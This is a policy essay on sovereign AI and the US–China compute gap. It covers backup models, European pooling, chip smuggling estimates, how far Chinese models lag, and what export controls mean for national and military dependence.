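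A sovereign cloud can satisfy a law that requires data to stay in the country. If the customer also encrypts the data and keeps the key, an operator that receives a CLOUD Act order could hand over only encrypted files. But encryption protects stored data better than data in use, because an AI model normally needs a document's unencrypted text to summarise it.

The US government could still order the operator to suspend the service, because the operator is American. Milward's best answer to this was Azure Local, a Microsoft product that can run some kinds of work for a time without a connection to the company. That could give a government time to move to another supplier, but it would get no further updates and might not have the best models, which developers seldom allow to run outside their own data centres.

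When the committee's chair asked about American control over cloud services, Milward replied that it would make little sense for the United States to cut off an ally that buys so much from it. The chair reminded him that the US government had been threatening to invade Greenland.

### Running models at home

A state gets more control if it owns the chips and runs the model itself. Woodward and Rogoyski consider this realistic even for countries with little AI capability, because running a finished model is much cheaper than training a new one. The table compares their estimates, the first three of which they describe as orders of magnitude.

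| What a state might buy | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Computing to run models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| An open-weight model adapted to a national language or purpose | Less than $10 million per model |
| Independent testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| One frontier model in late 2027 | $1 billion to $3 billion |
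| A cluster of 100,000 AI chips | $3 billion to $5 billion |
| A one-gigawatt AI data centre | Nearly $40 billion |

For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. With $25 million, a government could buy about 1,087 H100s at $23,000 each, enough for 16 groups of 64. The building, electricity and staff would cost extra, but the total would still be well within the first estimate.

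The country would still need American chips, but a US decision would take effect over years, as the chips aged. Woodward and Rogoyski advise users to have at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and an open-weight model as a backup. They also want essential services to practise switching to the backup, which seems sensible, since a model that has never handled a hospital's records may fail when the hospital needs it.

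The backup doesn't have to be the best model available, because a weaker one can do much defensive computer work, such as sorting activity logs or deciding which flaws to fix first. Switzerland trained Apertus, a model well below the frontier, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents and got better results than with one of Meta's models, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

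Britain has followed roughly this approach. It has a well-regarded institute for testing models and has committed £2 billion to increasing its public computing power 20-fold between 2025 and 2030. But if the world's AI compute keeps growing about 3.3-fold a year, it will increase almost 400-fold over those five years, leaving Britain with a much smaller share. Britain could run many good models but would still depend on American companies for the best ones.

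### Pooling European capacity

European countries could share the cost of larger projects. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and support four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 AI chips. Even five would have about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the roughly 550,000 already in SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre in the United States, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

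Data centres shared by EU member states would be large enough to train useful models and run them for many governments, which most member states couldn't afford to do separately. But pooling wouldn't change where the chips come from, and industrial electricity costs about twice as much in Europe as in the United States. Governments would also have to agree on who gets the capacity in a crisis, when several of them might need it at once.

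European countries may gain more by negotiating together. The Trump administration could offer France access to a model and refuse it to Poland, or ask each for different concessions. A joint position would make that harder, and would let them use both the EU's large market and the Netherlands' importance to chipmaking as leverage.

### Open-weight models as a hedge

A customer who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The United States had a similar problem in the 1990s, when it tried to restrict exports of strong encryption. The knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000.

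Most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese. After the June withdrawal, the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warned that countries might turn from American AI to Chinese alternatives. CEPA argued that European and Asian customers were already looking for less erratic suppliers.

Governments' own projects have shifted less so far. Of 25 national model projects that disclose the model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama. Chinese models were largely absent from such projects before 2025, but by mid-2026 projects in six countries were using them. Five of those countries, including Egypt, Singapore and the UAE, use Alibaba's Qwen. The sixth, Kazakhstan, reportedly built its national model on a Chinese system that isn't open, so it may have replaced dependence on US firms with dependence on a Chinese one.

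A downloaded model also becomes outdated, and China could stop releasing its next generation of models abroad. Compliance Week argues that this would take only a few additions to rules China has had since 2023. A government that relied on Kimi K3 would then be left with the 2026 version, which already trailed the best American models at hacking tasks, while its attackers got newer models. Anyone can also remove an open model's safeguards, and users can't easily check what the developer trained it on.

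In July 2026, much of the American industry protested after reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese models too. An association writing for 179 founders and companies asked the government to base safeguards on a model's abilities and uses rather than on whether its weights were public. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a public statement that defenders need models as capable as their attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, were making the opposite case.

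The dispute matters to a foreign government that plans to use a Chinese model through an American cloud company, because Washington could then affect both that government's main model and its backup. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that such a government keep a copy of the weights and enough chips to run them.

### Is AI like satellite navigation?

Woodward and Rogoyski compare sovereign AI with Galileo, Europe's satellite-navigation system. Until 2000, the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility helped persuade Europe to build Galileo, even though the United States was its ally. Russia revived its own system and China built another. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars.

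The comparison explains why American assurances may not stop other countries from building backups. An ally can believe that Washington is unlikely to cut it off and still decide that the damage from a cutoff would be too great to risk. The case for a backup is stronger in AI because the United States has withdrawn models from its allies, though only for a few weeks.

Matching the best AI models is much harder than building an alternative to GPS. The goal of a navigation system, to tell people accurately where they are, is fairly stable. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, more than 16 years after the United States stopped degrading the GPS signal, and it was still useful because GPS had not become hundreds of times better. By contrast, the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At those rates, a country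 that took five years to match today's best model would find that the new best one cost between 80 and 525 times as much to train. That growth may slow, but if it continued at anything close to those rates, a 16-year programme would have no realistic chance of catching up.

Europe could build its own satellites, whereas an AI programme needs chips that the US government can restrict. A satellite signal also costs no more to send to a million people than to one, but each new user of an AI model requires more computing power, so a backup that works for one ministry may be far too small for a whole country.

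In other respects, AI is easier to replicate than satellite navigation. Europe can copy Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot published for free, but it had no free navigation system to copy. A model that is a year or two behind can still translate documents and check software, while a quarter of a satellite constellation is almost useless for finding a position. Improved methods also halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so the cost of matching an older model falls quickly.

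Most new phones use both GPS and Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, but Galileo took away much of Washington's power to threaten Europe with a loss of navigation. Alternatives to American AI could similarly weaken threats to cut off hospitals and tax offices, where an older model may be good enough. Such threats would remain strongest for work that needs the newest models, such as finding software flaws before attackers do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) advises Washington to accept that no country will depend entirely on American AI, and to make access more predictable so that partners build with American technology instead of trying to avoid it.

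## How large the US advantage is, and how much of it cooperation explains

A threat to withhold American AI works only while other countries can't get enough AI elsewhere, and for now few can. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and 10% is in China. These shares come from customs records and data on domestic production, so they show where the chips are, not who owns them.

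Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates ownership by starting from chip sellers' revenue and assigning the chips to buyers using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post that uses Epoch's data, estimates that the main American cloud providers own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, or 80%. The American share is probably larger by ownership than by location because these companies also run data centres abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%, measured by electrical power rather than computing speed.

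The Chinese figures are less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound, because they cover only verified systems in a country that discloses little. Satellite images help with individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses them and company disclosures to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

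### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. Even at the top of Epoch's range, Huawei's output in those terms is 6% of Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Epoch expects Huawei to make all year.

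Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, but it moves data to and from its memory about as fast. If it costs $20,000, as Epoch assumes, it offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Memory speed matters for running finished models, although Huawei's less mature software probably uses the chip less efficiently than Nvidia's software uses its chips.

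Memory also limits how many chips Huawei can produce. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, and Chinese factories make very little of it. SemiAnalysis calculated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that China's main chipmaker, SMIC, could make tens of millions of Huawei's Ascend processors a year if it made nothing else, but Huawei can't use the processors without memory. Epoch estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory, and another third rely on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

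### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first method added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The second method estimated the number of dealers in China and multiplied it by how much each sells. The medians were 530,000 H100-equivalents for the first method and 700,000 for the second.

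This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because some of the same cases appear on both sides of the comparison. CNAS (2025) earlier gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, close to Epoch's figure for that year, but Epoch borrowed part of its method from CNAS. Customs data are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

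Much less is known about the chips that Chinese customers rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that American providers could have between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents left for Chinese customers after supplying American developers. The top of that range is more than four times the compute inside China at the end of 2025. Cloud providers don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know without some form of customer identification. The Commerce Department would have collected some of this information under the rule it proposed in January 2024.

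### How far behind Chinese models are

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department's testing institute, CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method comes from school examinations, where a statistician works out the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

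p = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 3<sup>460/200</sup>, or 12.5, times as good. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The lag in months comes from matching DeepSeek V4 to the American model of about the same ability, which was GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

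Other measures make the gap look small. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April, according to *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (Caixin Global, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) reported a gap of about 3% in October.

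These percentages are differences in test scores, and they shrink when the tests become too easy. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 scored 96% on graduate-level science questions and DeepSeek V4 scored 90%, but on difficult hacking challenges they scored 71% and 32%. An average of mostly easy tests will therefore make models look nearly equal even when they differ a good deal on hard work. The measured gap also depends on which tests are chosen. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI, by contrast, chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that no developer could have trained on.

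Epoch AI has the longest record, an index that combines many benchmarks. On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

The British and American institutes' joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 looked only at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives two main results:

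- On ExploitBench, the test based on 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32%. The best earlier open-weight model, China's GLM-5.2, scored 24%.
- On the simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it six and seven times. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so it was easier to attack than a well-run company's. The institutes called their results preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall rating is based only on ExploitBench.

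Kimi K3 looked much stronger on other work. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers, as a possible explanation for the contrast. That would fit the results, because American companies restrict what their models will say about hacking, which leaves rivals fewer such answers to copy.

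American developers have released stronger models since July, and Chinese developers have also made progress. In October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put GLM-5.3, the newest leading open-weight model, six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking.

### What DeepSeek tested

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was the first public test of the chip controls. Its performance was close enough to that of the best American models that US share prices fell briefly, and many people concluded that the controls had failed.

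DeepSeek trained R1 and its predecessor V3 on H800s, which the 2022 rule allowed. The models therefore showed what a skilled team could do with those chips, but not what would happen once the chips became old and China could legally import only much weaker ones.

DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, is better evidence on that question. DeepSeek's technical paper put it three to six months behind the best models, while CAISI estimated eight months. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* found no sign in it that Chinese companies were closing the gap. But V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. After two and a half years of tighter rules, China was still competing but had not caught up.

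Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. China AI Dispatch's *The Harder Half* points out that the controls were meant to prevent training on this scale. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether the claim is technically plausible. If Meituan's chips were as good as the average Huawei chip of 2026, the cluster would equal about 29,000 H100s, which is enough to train a serious model but only about 2.5% of Colossus 2. If the claim is true, Chinese developers are now limited mainly by the quantity of domestic chips rather than by whether those chips work.

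### Why a lead doesn't show its cause

The United States could have all of these advantages without any cooperation between its companies and its government. American developers have far more money than Chinese ones. US private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion, according to the Stanford index, and China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Chinese companies would probably buy fewer chips than American ones even without US export controls. But the controls may cause part of the revenue gap, since a company short of chips can't serve as many customers.

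Talent is a less obvious explanation for the US advantage. China produced 41% of the most important AI papers in the Stanford index, more than any other country. This count doesn't measure how many of the best researchers work for American companies, but it gives little reason to think that China lacks people who could build frontier models.

Taiwan's contribution is easier to measure. Epoch AI reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC will fit about 224 million transistors into each square millimetre of Nvidia's next chip, while the best process at China's SMIC reaches 113 million. TSMC's skill isn't an American achievement, but the foreign direct product rule, along with Dutch and Japanese limits on equipment, turned it into a US advantage over China. Huawei used TSMC for many of the processors in its best chip of 2025 despite the restrictions, and would surely have used it for more without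 them.

Nvidia also has an advantage in software. In 2024 Chinese customers legally received about a million Nvidia chips, mostly versions weakened to comply with US export controls, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its main AI chip (Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). Chinese customers preferred Nvidia even when its chips were weakened, which suggests that they would have bought much more from it without the controls.

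Some of China's shortage is also Beijing's doing, since it held back H200s that Washington had already approved.

The controls may also have changed how Chinese developers work. Jin and colleagues examined whether US restrictions were associated with a shift towards open AI in China. They counted how often developers on GitHub, a site for sharing software, forked projects (made their own copies) in the weeks around four US policy events, from the CHIPS Act of August 2022 to the chip rules of December 2024. They compared projects related to language models with other projects.

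Jin and colleagues found that, after the events they studied, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among developers they associated with China and by 0.012 among those they associated with the United States. Chinese researchers also published more on ways to save computing power. Jin and colleagues conclude that containment may be encouraging a more open and resilient Chinese ecosystem.

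The study's design supports an association at most. Jin and colleagues didn't know where the developers were, so they used the time of day, assigning everything up to hour 17 to China and the rest to the United States. GitHub records time in UTC, so if they used it unchanged, the "Chinese" group includes the whole European working day and the American morning. The study also covers only four events, and other things happened near them. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the rules of December 2024, which could have caused a burst of forking by itself. The research measure compares numbers of papers, so it would rise if Chinese output were growing faster than American output on every subject. China's enthusiasm for open models is real, but the study can't establish how much of it the controls caused.

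### A worked estimate

A rough calculation can show how much legal chip sales affect the gap in compute at the end of 2026. All quantities below are in H100-equivalents.

The estimate for the United States is about 32 million chips. This is 72% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025 (14.4 million) plus 78% of the 23 million expected from Nvidia in 2026 (17.9 million). The estimate is too low because it leaves out the chips that Google, Amazon and AMD supplied in 2026.

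For China, begin with the chips it had bought legally or made by the end of 2025. The 282,000 smuggled chips in Epoch's list of cases equal about a quarter of that stock, so the stock was about 1.2 million. Then add Epoch's 660,000 smuggled chips and Huawei's 880,000 for 2026:

1.2 million + 0.66 million + 0.88 million = 2.74 million.

This is also too low because it omits other Chinese chipmakers and anything smuggled in 2026. On these figures, the United States has 11.7 times as much compute as China. The table shows how that ratio changes with the volume of licensed sales and the low, middle and high estimates of past smuggling. The largest sales volume, 3 million H200s, comes from CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which warned that this many chips would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

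| Licensed H200s that reach China in 2026 | Ratio with 290,000 smuggled | Ratio with 660,000 smuggled | Ratio with 1.6 million smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 11.7 | 8.7 |
| 100,000 (roughly Nvidia's licensed sales in the October quarter) | 13.0 | 11.3 | 8.5 |
| 879,000 (everything BIS had approved by May) | 9.8 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| 3 million (CFR's case) | 6.0 | 5.6 | 4.8 |

The sales made by late 2026 barely change the ratio, but sales of 3 million chips would cut it by about half, to 5.6. If every chip sold to China meant one fewer for an American buyer, the ratio would fall a little further, to 5.1. If the imports instead drove Huawei out of the market and China lost all 880,000 of its domestic chips, the ratio would be 6.6. Imports could hurt Huawei, as supporters of sales argue, but over a single year China would gain far more compute from them than it would lose.

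The same figures can be used to guess how large the US lead would be without chip controls. China accounted for 21% of Nvidia's revenue in 2022. If it had bought 21% of Nvidia's output in 2026, or about 4.8 million H100-equivalents, and American buyers had gone without those chips, the ratio would be about 3.6. The United States would still lead comfortably because of its money and industry. Denial might therefore explain why the lead is about twelve to one rather than about four to one. This guess may understate the effect of denial because it leaves out extra Chinese purchases in earlier years and treats Huawei's output as fixed, although controls on equipment and memory hold it down. It overstates the effect if Beijing would have restricted such large imports anyway.

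Most of that effect comes from companies obeying the law. The smuggling figures allow a rough estimate of what more willing cooperation could have added. If American suppliers and their customers had stopped all 660,000 smuggled chips, the ratio would now be about 15 instead of 12, which is a worthwhile gain but smaller than the effect of the controls themselves.

Rented compute could greatly reduce the US advantage. If Chinese companies rent 670,000 H100-equivalents and all of them come out of the American total, the ratio of usable compute falls from 11.7 to about 9. If they rent 9 million, it falls to about 2. The uncertainty about rental is larger than the effect of any licensed sale so far, so BIS had good reason to turn to remote access in November.

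A compute ratio also doesn't translate directly into months. Better methods halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, a country with a twelfth of the compute would need more than three and a half halvings, or over two years, to make up the shortfall, yet Chinese models trail by only seven or eight months. Distillation and rented chips may explain part of this discrepancy. Another part arises because no developer uses a whole country's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI compute goes to users other than frontier labs, and *AI Chip Owners* notes that Google and Meta use a lot of theirs to choose which advertisements and posts to show.

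### From compute to military advantage

More compute helps a military only if it produces better tools that soldiers and spies use. The US lead in models is short compared with the time military purchasing takes. Anthropic spent 18 months getting the clearance it needed for top-secret work, more than twice as long as Chinese models lag behind US ones on average. A cleared supplier can deliver its next model much faster, but the Pentagon gave up that benefit with Anthropic when it ordered officials to remove Claude.

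Denying China chips is also unlikely to leave its military without enough to run models. An army might want 10,000 H100s for intelligence analysis and planning, which would run about 150 copies of Kimi K3. Those chips would be less than half a percent of the Chinese stock in the estimate above, and the government can give the military priority. Chip controls can hurt the Chinese military mainly by making the models available to it worse than American ones, or by slowing research that needs a lot of compute.

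C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that advanced chips power a surveillance system in China aimed at religious and ethnic minorities and political dissidents. This is some public evidence that the Chinese state uses compute, but domestic surveillance doesn't measure strength against another military.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a Chinese espionage campaign that had used its AI model. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the model invented some results, so people had to check its work. Limits on chip exports to China could not have stopped the attackers, because they used an American model running on American-controlled servers. Anthropic could see the activity on its own service, and by reporting it gave the US government and the public information that officials might not have found themselves.

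Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that, over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. It also found that the models' attacks were fairly easy to detect. Such tests measure what models can do, but there is almost no public evidence on how much American or Chinese forces have gained from using models in operations.

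Better models can make the side that gets them first more vulnerable for a time. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that models find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. An American hospital that learns of a serious flaw from Mythos in April is safer only if it installs the fix before a Chinese model can find the same flaw, perhaps seven months later.
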